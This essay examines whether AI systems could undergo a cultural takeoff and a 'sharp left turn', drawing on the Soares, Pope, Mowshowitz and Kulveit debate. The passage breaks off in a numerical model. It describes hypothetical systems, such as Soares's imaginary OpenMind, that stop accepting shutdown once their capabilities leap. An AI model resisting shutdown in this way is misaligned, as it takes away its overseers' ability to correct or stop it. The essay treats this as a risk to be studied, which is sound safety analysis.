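# Could AI have its own cultural takeoff? Learning loops that might produce a sharp left turn

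## The human cultural takeoff, the sharp left turn, and four ways AI might repeat them

The human cultural takeoff is the rise in human capability that followed once learned knowledge accumulated across generations. It was very fast by the standards of biological evolution, and it led to inventions such as aircraft and vaccines. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years over whether AI systems could have a similar takeoff, in which each system builds on what earlier ones learned and abilities improve much faster than before. Some of them expect this to bring a loss of control over the systems' goals. Nate Soares called this combination a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

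### How culture accumulates

Many animals have culture in the sense that they learn habits from one another. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced, and the tradition then stayed the same. Culture is cumulative when habits also improve as they are passed on. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set four conditions for it: someone changes a behaviour or an artefact, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce successive improvements. Researchers often call this the ratchet effect, after the device that turns in only one direction.

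The Inughuit of northwest Greenland lost some of the technology their ancestors had accumulated. Those ancestors arrived around 1250 with kayaks, large skin boats and whaling harpoons. The group lived in isolation from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, and according to *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018), they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears by the time European explorers met them in the 1810s. They hunted from the ice, so they had to catch in spring whatever they would need in summer, when the ice was gone. In the 1860s about sixteen migrants came from Baffin Island in Canada. One of them told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that the migrants had taught the Inughuit to build and hunt from kayaks, shoot with bows and spear salmon. The migrants adopted the Inughuit sledge, which was better than their own.

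This is not a clean experiment, because a shortage of wood helped to end kayak building. But according to Hastrup, Andersen, Grønnow and colleagues (2018), in *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, wood had become available by the time of the migration, and the migrants still had to teach people what to make from it. The Inughuit of 1850 and those of 1900 differed in what a child could learn from the adults nearby, with no plausible genetic change between them.

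The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, quoted by Mesoudi and Thornton, note that the same kind of brain lets contemporary peoples live in very different environments. The !Kung live in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit on Arctic ice and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay, each with skills that no single person could have invented. Capability could therefore rise while the brain's design hardly changed. Brains did grow a great deal after the human line split from that of chimpanzees, and cumulative culture on the human scale may have needed that growth. Once the capacity existed, though, further gains could come through teaching, which takes years, rather than genetic change, which takes many generations. Some evolutionary psychologists disagree with this account and attribute complex human behaviour to evolved individual cognition, with culture playing little part.

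If the account is right, the process does not depend on brilliant individuals. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can quite rapidly produce adaptations that no genius could. Individual reasoning can even do damage. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, and amounts too small to taste are still harmful over the long term, so a clever cook who skipped some of the leaching and toasting because the food tasted fine without it would slowly poison the family. No one has to know everything, either. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo that collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew them all.

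Some ratchets soon stop. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, researchers let a homing pigeon learn a route and paired it with a naive bird, then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new naive one, through five "generations". The chains ended with shorter routes than those of control birds that flew alone or in fixed pairs, which satisfies all four conditions for cumulative culture. But the improvement ends once the birds find the shortest route home. Much of human culture has no such fixed end point, probably because people combine inventions, put old ones to new uses and create new problems to solve, as cars created a need for better car tyres. An AI system that improved itself for a few rounds and then stalled would be like the pigeons.

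### What Soares claimed

Alignment is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers meant it to do. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He describes the task as working out how to aim such a system at any goal at all, which he thinks is harder than choosing the goal.

His claim has two parts, and the first is a leap in capability. Soares guesses that at some point a team will have an AI whose skills generalize far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. It would probably need no specific training for its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

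The other part is a failure of alignment at the same moment, when the system's good behaviour turns out to have been shallow. He again argues from evolution. Natural selection shaped human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind. It did so through hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough at the time. When humans later became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

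Soares expects the same asymmetry in AI because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. He thinks this pulls capable systems toward that kind of thinking, but he sees no comparable pull toward the goals their developers intended. Worse, a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, which works against the training that made it accept shutdown.

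He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to leave a game when the operators remove them, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the systems' capabilities leap, and they stop accepting shutdown. If Soares is right, good behaviour before the leap is weak evidence about behaviour after it, which makes his claim hard to test in advance. He concedes this and calls it inconvenient. He says he might change his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn, though he could not specify the thresholds beforehand.

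A fast takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capabilities, whatever happens to alignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scale AI Impacts reproduces, used the term only for a rise lasting minutes to days and called one lasting decades or centuries slow. Other writers use different cutoffs. Suppose a system went within days from writing passable code to outperforming every laboratory in the world, and throughout did what its developers asked and let them switch it off. That would be a fast takeoff, and perhaps a dangerous one given what its owners might do with it, but not a sharp left turn. Evidence that AI could enter a fast learning loop therefore supports the capability part of Soares's claim but doesn't prove the alignment part.

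The human precedent was disputed well before 2022. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval. He thought the contrast between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or for accumulating culture, so a simple change could improve those abilities enormously, whereas AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful and would find such improvements along the way. Richard Ngo replied in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that developers overlook simple improvements too, and that small changes in a species may bring sudden gains once culture is involved. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability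 *p*, a chain of copying reaches its first failure after 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, so raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the average length from 10 steps to 20. Ngo called his arguments speculative and moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

Soares knew of another objection but did not answer it. It held that humans surpassed other animals simply by inventing culture, and that nothing arising inside an existing culture could repeat this. Quintin Pope took up a version of the objection in 2023, arguing that language models already absorb ideas at roughly the human rate.

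### What a language model keeps and what it loses

Whether AI systems could build up anything like culture depends on where their learning is stored. Most of the argument today concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learned in training.

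Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. An algorithm compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming languages and much of the reasoning that people have written down.

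Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, human judges or automatic checks score the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic check might compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a set of tests on a program it wrote. As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, developers hope that reasoning habits learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them. This has happened to some extent, at least in science and mathematics.

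After the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Anything new goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. This includes the user's request, any documents, search results, and what the model has written so far. The model can learn from this text. For example, given the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, it can often write working code for that tool. But when the session ends, the window empties, and the next session starts from the weights alone.

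Suppose a coding assistant spends a morning discovering that a company's tests fail only because one server's clock is wrong, and then works around the fault. The next day, a new session of the same model has to discover the fault again unless someone wrote it down. Mesoudi and Thornton exclude from cumulative culture any improvement that disappears with the individual who made it, and most of what a model learns in a session disappears this way. Byrnes contrasts this with a person who notices a mistake and revises a lasting belief, and with a scientific community that removes the mistake from its next textbook. In the models available when he wrote, he found accumulation only within a context window or during training.

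Pretraining gives every new model a huge inheritance of knowledge, but most of it comes from human work. A model's own discoveries outlast the session only if a record of them survives outside the weights or later training changes the weights.

### Four candidate loops

In a self-sustaining learning loop, an AI system's outputs keep improving its later abilities, without human input at each round and without soon reaching a limit. Four arrangements might produce such a loop. Each needs an equivalent of human generations and something for the next generation to inherit. On Byrnes's account, it must also produce ideas, keep the better ones and build on them.

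A model can train on its own outputs. It attempts a task many times, a verifier (any process that tells better outputs from worse ones) selects the good attempts, and the developer trains the model or its successor on them. Each round of training is a generation, and the inheritance is the selected outputs and the resulting weights. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero kept getting better at chess in roughly this way, with the rules of the game determining who won. Byrnes notes that mathematics has a comparable verifier in proof assistants such as Lean, which check formal proofs, but military strategy and moral philosophy have none.

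Memory and learning after deployment would keep what a system now loses when a session ends. The simpler version is persistent memory, in which the system writes notes or stores working code outside its weights and reads them in later sessions. The coding assistant, for example, could leave a note about the faulty clock. The more ambitious version is continual learning, in which the system gains lasting knowledge and skills after its main training without losing what it knew, for instance through further changes to its weights. Here a generation is a session or a task, and the next one inherits either the notes or the altered weights. Notes help only once they are back in the context window, so a large store is of little use if the system can't find the right note.

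Sharing between agents is the arrangement closest to human culture. An agent is a model that acts in steps and uses tools such as a web browser, and one company can run thousands of them at once. If an agent finds a better method and posts it to a common library, other agents can adopt it, improve it and post the result. Each new group of agents that starts from the library is then a generation that inherits what earlier ones posted. Files copy almost perfectly, so Ngo's probability *p* is close to 1 for the text itself. But the next agent may still misapply the method, and bad methods copy as well as good ones. Agents running the same model also start with identical weights, so they can only share what they learn from their separate experience.

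In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. Each generation is a version of the model, and it inherits the training methods, code and experimental results that earlier versions produced. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses OpenAI's coding model Codex as an example. If Codex did 1% of the work of creating a new AI, more advanced systems might do 5% and then 50%, and each increase would bring the next system sooner. The human precedent fits this loop worst, because culture changed what people knew but barely changed the design of their brains, whereas AI research changes the design of the AI. Soares considers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, only one possible route to a sharp left turn. He observes that humans outstripped the other animals without the understanding or control of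 their own minds needed to improve themselves this way.

The four loops can also feed into one another. Notes in a shared library can become training data for the next model, and an automated researcher might find a better way to store memories. So even if one loop is limited on its own, a combination might go further.

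## The argument of 2023: does AI still have a cultural takeoff ahead of it?

In April 2023, Quintin Pope disputed Soares's argument from human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) agreed that human capability had risen abruptly, but he traced the rise to a kind of waste in evolution that AI developers already avoid. If he is right, AI has no takeoff of the human kind ahead of it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the post first prize in an essay contest, which prompted Zvi Mowshowitz to write a long rebuttal in October, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Both men were reasoning about the causes of a single historical event, and neither had measurements that could settle the question.

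### What died with each animal

Pope describes two processes of improvement, one nested inside the other. The outer process is natural selection, which shifts a species' genes slightly in each generation. The inner process is the learning that each animal's brain does during its life. In most species, he says, what an animal learns disappears when it dies. If an animal spends years finding out which plants make it ill, its young still begin with only their instincts.

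Humans added a step before death, in which the old teach the young some of what they know. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, the machine-learning technique of training one model on another's outputs. The next generation gets better "training data" than the last one had, so it learns more.

Pope explains the suddenness the same way. Individual brains improved smoothly as they grew or became more efficient, but this made little difference for a long time because almost everything they learned was lost when they died. Once some of it was passed on, progress sped up enormously, even though no brain had suddenly become a much better learner. There was an overhang, a large unused resource that a small change could put to use. Pope thinks any training process with this structure would make the same kind of jump as soon as each learner could build on its predecessor's work.

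### Checking the estimate

Pope roughly estimates the waste by assuming that a brain makes two updates (small adjustments to what it has learned) per second and that a human generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Pope then assumes that only one ten-thousandth of this learning enters the culture and stays there. That leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, compared with one from natural selection, and Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

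In his later reply to Mowshowitz, Pope gave a much larger figure of about nine orders of magnitude, or a factor of a billion. This appears to be the raw count of 1.2 billion updates, before any allowance for what people forget or never teach. With the allowance from the original post, about five orders of magnitude remain. The larger figure fairly describes how much learning was going on, but the reply uses it for learning that culture put to effective use. The smaller figure describes how much culture saved, so the reply overstates Pope's own estimate by a factor of 10,000.

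A bigger problem is that the calculation treats one brain update and one genetic update as steps of equal size. Pope thinks this is conservative, because the brain probably learns by a stronger method than natural selection, so each of its steps should achieve more. One reason to doubt this is that a genetic update reflects the lives and deaths of a whole population and can shift many genes at once, while a brain update may only store the memory of a meal. Another is that much of what people learn isn't new. Every child learns to walk and to recognise faces, as its parents did, and the ten-thousandth of its learning that a generation passes on may mostly be what it received from the generation before. On the other hand, the estimate counts only one brain, when thousands of people learn at the same time, although their learning overlaps a great deal.

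The historical record gives a rough test of the idea that one generation of culture is worth 100,000 generations of genetic change, or two million years of evolution. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who had studied neuroscience and some anthropology noted that *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, spread out of Africa around 55,000 years ago, and began farming only around 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, tools improved gradually. More than 14,000 generations lived between the origin of the species and the first farms, and it's hard to believe that each of them achieved as much as two million years of natural selection.

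So the ratio can't be the rate at which human capability grew. Pope could answer that early people passed on far less than one ten-thousandth of what they learned, which would fit the record better. But then the takeoff came from a slow rise in the share they passed on, and from whatever caused that rise, and looks less like the release of a single blockage. The commenter thought culture was necessary for the takeoff but not sufficient. In the commenter's view, it also needed better-organised brains, large populations and enough specialisation to give some people time to think, and the real turning point was the scientific and industrial revolution.

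If one genetic update were worth a thousand brain updates, culture would still be about 120 times faster than genes, but if it were worth 100,000, culture would be only slightly faster. The weaker claim, that culture can change much faster than genes, doesn't depend on these figures, since the Inughuit gained kayaks and bows within one lifetime. But Pope's argument also depends on the size of the ratio, because he goes on to say that nothing in AI development comes near it.

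### Why AI training looked different to Pope

To reproduce the conditions of human evolution, a developer would have to train a vast number of small models from scratch, delete each one, slightly change the common design, and start again. Pope pointed out that nobody uses computing power this way. The best method known is to train one large model, following scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how performance improves with model size, data and compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Developers do train small trial models first, and OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubted that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final training run.

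He cites experiments with nested learning processes as further support. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more compute on its inner process than on its outer one, and a later paper reported about the same performance with almost all of the inner computation removed. Even the highest of these ratios, 40, is far below the roughly one billion he attributes to evolution.

He also considers the objection that developers train each new model from scratch and so throw away the compute that went into the old one, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. He answers that each leading model uses several times more compute than the one before, so the old runs add up to little. The arithmetic supports this. If each model uses ten times the compute of its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% of what the newest one did. If each uses only twice as much, the earlier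 ones together still used no more than the newest. Even then, perfect reuse would at most double the effective compute, which is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

Pope concludes from this that if people understand the mechanism behind the human takeoff, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, they should not refer to evolution at all when they forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to worry about fires, such as fuel tank fires in a crash, but they can learn nothing about them from EVO-Inc.

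Pope then lists what a developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism as the human one. The developer would have to deliberately build an obvious inner learner and train it toward objectives that don't mention human goals. They would also have to give it about a billion times more optimization power (capacity to search for and keep improvements) than the outer process has, and let it run without supervision. Pope regards this as the equivalent of the landmines, and a bad idea even for a developer who cares only about capability.

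### The two loops he still allowed

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, and he names two loops that could produce one. The first is automated AI research, where he expects progress to accelerate sharply around when AI systems contribute more than people do. The second is AI systems that seek out or refine their own training data. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might gather and analyse new biological data in a rapid cycle that far outpaced human science.

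He expects both AI loops to bring a smaller jump than culture did. Culture was several orders of magnitude faster than the process it replaced, and he thinks neither loop would suddenly bring such a large speedup. He also expects developers to have an easier time, since they can already experiment on systems that explore and learn, and he thinks alignment would mostly carry over.

He also expects the gains to be less general. He argues that humans became capable in so many fields because each generation added to what the next could learn from, not because of a small change in the brain. For an AI to suddenly become capable in many more fields, its training data would have to expand to match. He argues that an AI can refine existing data only so far before it must run experiments in the new field, much as scientists can develop a theory only so far without observations.

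This reasoning fits the data loop better than it fits automated research. A new set of biological measurements mainly helps with biology, but automated research might find a better training method, which could improve a model in every subject that its existing data covers. Pope may still be right that no method will produce knowledge of a field from nothing, but a general gain doesn't require such a method.

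In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope called the data loop's resemblance to human culture moderate, because the loop feeds one generation's output into the next one's training. He rated automated research's resemblance low, because people never redesigned their own brains. He also thought the data loop was riskier than automated research, because a model's values come more from its data than from its architecture. Still, he did not expect the data loop to release a stored resource on the scale that human culture did.

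### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered that Pope had described a cultural takeoff for AI in other terms. He argued that AI systems that contribute to AI research are very much like humans working out how to train other humans, and that AI systems that seek training data are like humans preparing material to teach others, especially their children. Pope credits these same human activities with the human takeoff.

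Mowshowitz also found the claim of a smaller jump unconvincing. He saw no reason why an AI that could work as a human-level researcher, at machine speed and in many parallel copies, would not speed up research by orders of magnitude. He noted that OpenAI's Superalignment project, under Jan Leike, relied on something like this in its plan to have AI systems do alignment research. He didn't think it would change much if AI automated some roles before others and so spread the acceleration out. He expected the progression from AI that speeds up human work to vast superintelligence to take years at most. He considered that "a sharp enough left turn" compared with the information age, which had lasted decades, industrial civilisation, which had lasted centuries, farming, which had lasted millennia, and the cultural transmission before it, which had lasted tens of thousands of years.

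Part of this disagreement is about what "sharp" means. Pope compares the new rate of progress with the old one, so AI progress would have to become perhaps 100,000 times faster to match the speedup from human culture. Mowshowitz considers how much time the progress would take. AI research already moves quickly, so a tenfold acceleration, though modest by Pope's measure, could fit ten years of progress into one. Calendar time matters more to anyone who has to test a system, pass a law or decide whether to switch something off, but that isn't evidence that the acceleration will happen. In his question about the human-level researcher, Mowshowitz assumes a system that can already do the job, and the sequence of shrinking eras shows that earlier transitions were fast, but not what would drive the next one.

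On generality, Mowshowitz used Pope's account against him. Each cultural gain may have been specific when it came, he argued, but enough of them together made humans general. When people ran into a bottleneck, they used the abilities they had just acquired to get past it. If human breadth came from repeated teaching and redesign, as Pope holds, then AI systems under repeated redesign should become broader too. This is a reasonable reading of Pope's premises, although it supports a gradual increase in breadth more than a sudden one.

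He also objected to the list of conditions. He thought what mattered was whether the inner learner exists, not whether a developer created it on purpose, and he questioned why it should need a billion times more optimization power rather than simply more of the relevant kind. If EVO-Inc., the carmaker that fitted landmines to its cars, had dominated the market and built the best cars of its day, he thought people would learn a good deal from it about how far to trust companies to notice obvious dangers.

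His most general argument was a counterfactual. If human civilisation had taken millions of years to reach its present state through slow, steady gains, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, anyone who learned this would surely worry less about a sharp left turn in AI. The history that actually happened is therefore evidence that should make people worry more.

### Pope's answer in probabilities

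Pope's reply, which he posted as a comment and which was longer than Mowshowitz's article, began by restating the dispute as one about likelihoods. Let *E* be what happened to humans, meaning the cultural takeoff together with their indifference to genetic fitness. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning processes causes sharp left turns, in AI as well as in evolution. Pope takes Soares to believe roughly this:

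P(*E* if *G* is true) ≈ 1

P(*E* if *G* is false) ≈ 0

On those numbers, the human case is very strong evidence for *G*. Pope accepts the first line but changes the second to about 1, because evolution's waste of learning would have produced *E* whether or not any general feature existed. Observing *E* then favours neither hypothesis.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on *G* after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the first probability and divided by the second. The second probability can make a large difference. Suppose someone starts out giving *G* a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If *E* had only a 5% chance without *G*, the odds rise to 5 to 1, or 83%. If *E* had a 95% chance without *G*, the 20% rises only to 21%.

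It is hard to be confident that evolution's waste was enough by itself. Pope formed his explanation after the fact to fit a single case, and the long, slow period before farming already fits it awkwardly. Suppose there is a 70% chance that his mechanism was sufficient, and that otherwise *E* would have been very unlikely without *G*. The probability of *E* without *G* is then about 0.7, and the probability of *G* rises from 20% to 26%. "No evidence" would therefore be too strong, but the human case would be only weak evidence for a general tendency, well short of what Soares needs.

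The same arithmetic applies to Mowshowitz's counterfactual. He is right that if a gradual history would have lowered the chance of *G*, the abrupt one must raise it. The size of the increase depends on how likely a gradual history was. Pope called the imagined world nearly impossible and said it would contradict almost all his ideas about how learning processes gain capability. If he is right, the abrupt history was close to certain from the start, and seeing it should hardly change anyone's estimate of *G*. Mowshowitz didn't find such a world so strange, and said he could easily write a novel set in one. Another commenter pointed out that being able to write fiction about a world doesn't make it plausible.

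In the rest of his reply, Pope granted that evolution and AI development have things in common, since both obey the same physics, but he argued that a shared cause can play different roles in the two. One example is the rule that a stronger learning process running for more steps makes more progress. In AI development, this rule implies that larger training runs will keep producing better models, as they have before. The same rule implies an explosion when combined with a sudden ability to keep a vast amount of learning that was previously wasted, an opportunity he thinks only evolution had. A forecaster who confirmed the rule from human history would therefore learn nothing new about AI.

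So he rejected grading how similar an AI loop is to culture and then assigning risk in proportion. He proposed building a causal model of each process, using human history to update whatever the two models share, and seeing what follows for AI. His own attempt produced only truisms, such as that more optimization leads to faster progress and that human-level intelligence is possible. He also objected that Mowshowitz's phrase about a sharp enough left turn covered only speed and not a failure of alignment. Mowshowitz replied that he expects a large enough rise in capability to break alignment under all known techniques. That is a separate claim, which the comparison of timescales does not support.

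### How close must a parallel be?

In his follow-up comments, Mowshowitz said the main disagreement was over how close a parallel has to be, with Pope requiring a much closer match than he did before the human case can count. He said neither of them fully understood why the other held such an extreme position. He still didn't see why nine orders of magnitude should be required, or why it mattered whether a developer created the inner learner deliberately, since evolution never did anything deliberately.

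They did move closer on some points. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read Pope's rejection of evolutionary evidence more broadly than Pope intended. He also agreed that if the human outcome was bound to happen, citing it is pointless and people should discuss the underlying mechanisms instead. He suggested that evolution keeps coming up because most people would never guess those mechanisms without seeing the result first. Mowshowitz noticed, too, that he had been using "sharp left turn" more loosely than Pope, for many episodes in which people gain new knowledge and options and start to behave very differently.

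A loose analogy between AI and human culture can still be useful if it holds for the features that caused the human takeoff. On Pope's account, the human jump was so large because so much learning had been going to waste. AI would need comparable waste to make a comparable jump, however much it resembled culture in other ways. The rise continued afterwards because each generation started from what the last one had found and added to it. Both of Pope's AI loops share that feature, so Mowshowitz's comparison is a good reason to take them seriously. However, neither the comparison nor anything else in human history could show how large AI's gain in each round would be.

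### A later attempt to restate the dispute

In September 2025, *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* tried to recast both positions in terms of "optimization slack", meaning how much an inner learning process can do before the outer one corrects it. Evolution left an enormous amount of slack, because a brain could take trillions of learning steps during a life while natural selection responded only to whether the animal reproduced. In these terms, Soares's argument concerns a powerful learner running with hardly any correction, and Pope's reply is that evolution's slack came from a blockage between generations that AI training does not have. The post compares current training to a single continuous lifetime.

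It also brings in a thought experiment from Byrnes, whose *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and then leaves them alone until 2025. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and thinks Ev is a closer match for an AI programmer. In terms of slack, the important part is her long absence, and the practical question is how long AI systems will learn and act before anyone checks on them.

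However, "slack" can mean either learning that is wasted because nothing carries it forward or learning that is unsupervised because nothing corrects it. Culture reduced the waste but increased the second kind of slack, letting people's behaviour drift further from what natural selection had favoured. A loop in which AI agents kept all their notes and no human read them would do the same. Waste matters for how fast capability could jump, and lack of supervision matters for whether alignment would hold.

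The post acknowledges that nobody has a measure of slack. It suggests counting the unsupervised steps of reasoning between one rewarded action and the next, and proposes an experiment in which one agent gets frequent feedback and another gets little, to see whose good behaviour carries over better to a new situation. It also notes an objection from Jan Kulveit, who doubts that anyone knows which human innovation made the difference. A reply beneath the post argues that the amount of slack would not settle the dispute. According to the reply, people on Pope's side would concede if they saw that AI training left a lot of slack, but people on Soares's side would not be reassured to find only a little, because they also doubt that humanity could or would make good use of the chance to supervise.

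### Does AI development have an overhang of its own?

Pope made a good case that there is no overhang in the compute of past training runs or in the tuning of new ones, but there could be one elsewhere.

Most of the work that models do after training disappears with the session. This resembles the death of a pre-cultural animal, which takes what it learned with it, more than anything in Pope's account of training. In 2023, a commenter called Thane used this point to dispute the premise that AI already had its equivalent of culture. A person who proves a theorem can show it to a colleague, who can use it without repeating the proof, but a language model that proved one would run out of context and forget it. Thane argued that further training might make the model better at proofs of that kind but would not give it the theorem as a fact it could apply freely.

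Other commenters thought he was asking more of models than people can manage. They argued that people also need several repetitions before a new fact sticks, and that models can use a fact well while it is in the context window. One commenter noted that retrieval or further training could make such discoveries permanent. Both sides agreed that models were discarding some of what they worked out, but disagreed about how hard it would be to recover.

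It's hard to say how much is at stake. Measured by compute, this overhang looks small beside the human one. If a developer used as much compute to run its models as to train them, learning from all of that work would about double the compute that contributes to learning. To reach Pope's factor of 100,000, the developer would have to use 100,000 times as much compute to run models as to train them. But compute is a poor measure of knowledge, for the same reason that brain updates are. One session might reformat a spreadsheet, while another might discover a method that thousands of later sessions could use. No one in the 2023 exchange established what share of sessions produces anything worth keeping.

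A better way of learning could also create an overhang. Pope accepts comparisons between AI and the human brain, though not between AI and evolution, and he notes that brains need far less training data than GPT-4. He concludes that there must be designs that learn from far less. If someone found one, they could immediately use the data centres and text collections built for today's methods. That fits the definition of an overhang better than old training runs do, although Pope does not call it one and argues that better algorithms affect capability continuously. Christiano's point about evolution and chimpanzees also applies here, because developers are already looking for more efficient methods and should use up the overhang gradually. But that is an expectation about how discoveries arrive, and a large one could still come all at once.

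Copying would then spread any gain. Another commenter observed that books and computers already transmit knowledge easily, but a person still needs years to absorb it before using it, and nobody can copy a trained brain. Once a model's weights encode a skill, developers can copy those weights, and every copy has the skill without further training.

The human takeoff also continued long after any stored resource should have run out. Byrnes objects to treating it as a one-time step from no science to some science, and he is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years. He thinks Pope explained how people pass on ideas, which language models can also do, but left out how people select ideas and keep building on them. An AI system that acquired those abilities could begin to take off without any initial overhang. Byrnes expects that transition to take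 longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

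## What a learning loop needs before its gains accumulate

Pope argued that humans took off because they could pass on what they learned. Earlier animals also learned a great deal, but nearly all of it died with them. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that ways of passing things on had evolved long before humans appeared. Beavers inherit dams that earlier beavers built, young animals imitate their parents, and mothers pass on microbes and hormonal signals. Kulveit argued that passing on what one has learned is so useful that ways to do it evolved repeatedly, yet only humans took off.

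### Full channels and idle ones

Kulveit's main example is the mirror neuron, a brain cell that fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. About 10% of neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. Kulveit regards them as a high-capacity channel through which the young can copy their parents' behaviour. He finds it suspicious that, if monkeys already had such a channel, the enormous gains Pope describes were still available. The channel's high capacity is a guess, because Kulveit recommends estimating how much information it could carry but gives no figure himself.

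Pope accepted that other animals also pass knowledge between generations, but answered that their channels for doing so are more or less full. In his graph of useful information over generations, the line for genetic information rises slowly. A full channel adds a second line a fixed distance above the first, because each generation learns roughly the same things from its parents. The second line becomes steeper only if the channel can carry more and more, so that each generation adds its discoveries to a growing stock. The meerkats that learned to eat hard-boiled eggs are an example of a full channel, since their tradition never improved.

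Kulveit replied that animals might pass on little even when their channels could carry more, because teaching and learning take time and energy that the extra knowledge may not justify. He suspects that early humans used their channels as much as was worthwhile, until some other change made learning more valuable and natural selection favoured people who could absorb more. In that case, the unusual human capacity for absorbing knowledge is partly a result of the takeoff. He notes that chihuahuas also differ greatly from wolves, but nobody attributes this to an overhang of loyalty in their ancestors.

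He doesn't claim to know what the other change was. Fire is one candidate, because cooked food takes less energy to digest. Symbolic language is another. He compares it to plugging a modem into an old telephone line, which could always carry far more than a voice but needed the modem to use that capacity. He also considers culture itself, as a search that many brains carry out together. Once each person with an idea passes it to more than one other on average, the idea spreads, and a population can try many ideas at once and keep the useful ones.

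These accounts have different implications for AI. Computers copy text and weights almost perfectly, and pretraining already gives each model more text than any person could read. If humans took off because their channel widened, Pope is right that AI is already past that point. But if they took off because they began to use the channel differently, the important change could still be ahead for AI, even with an excellent channel. Kulveit illustrates this with a fantasy world where repeating a certain 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Every ancestor there could have transmitted 128 bits, and the jump comes when one of them happens on the right string.

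Pope answered that he had meant that the overhang was necessary for the takeoff, not sufficient. He thought other conditions must have mattered too, such as not living entirely in water, but that any full explanation would still include the overhang, which AI development lacks. Kulveit asked what would count as a resource under this broader claim, and whether the energy stored in wood would. He thought Pope's position was becoming easier to defend and less informative about AI.

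Kulveit's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Pope's graph describes the difference between humans and other animals well, but it doesn't explain why one channel began to grow. The archaeological record may not explain it either. Another participant in the discussion claimed, without giving a source, that Neanderthal stone tools made half a million years apart were functionally identical, and concluded that the Neanderthals' capacity to pass on toolmaking must have been full. Even if this strong claim about the tools is true, they would look the same if Neanderthals had plenty of spare capacity but rarely invented anything.

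An online discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps …?*, considers whether other species lack the beginnings of culture because of an evolutionary oversight or because those beginnings are of little use to an animal far below the human level. The answer would not settle whether AI progress will be gradual or come in jumps. According to the discussion there, clever developers might find a gradual path even if usefulness rises in jumps. Developers might also progress in jumps while usefulness rises smoothly, because they accumulate computer hardware while waiting for an important idea.

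### A ceiling and how a loop could escape it

A small model makes the difference between a fixed advantage and a compounding one easier to see. Its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the useful knowledge it inherits and adds a fixed amount *c* of its own:

knowledge next generation = *f* × knowledge now + *c*

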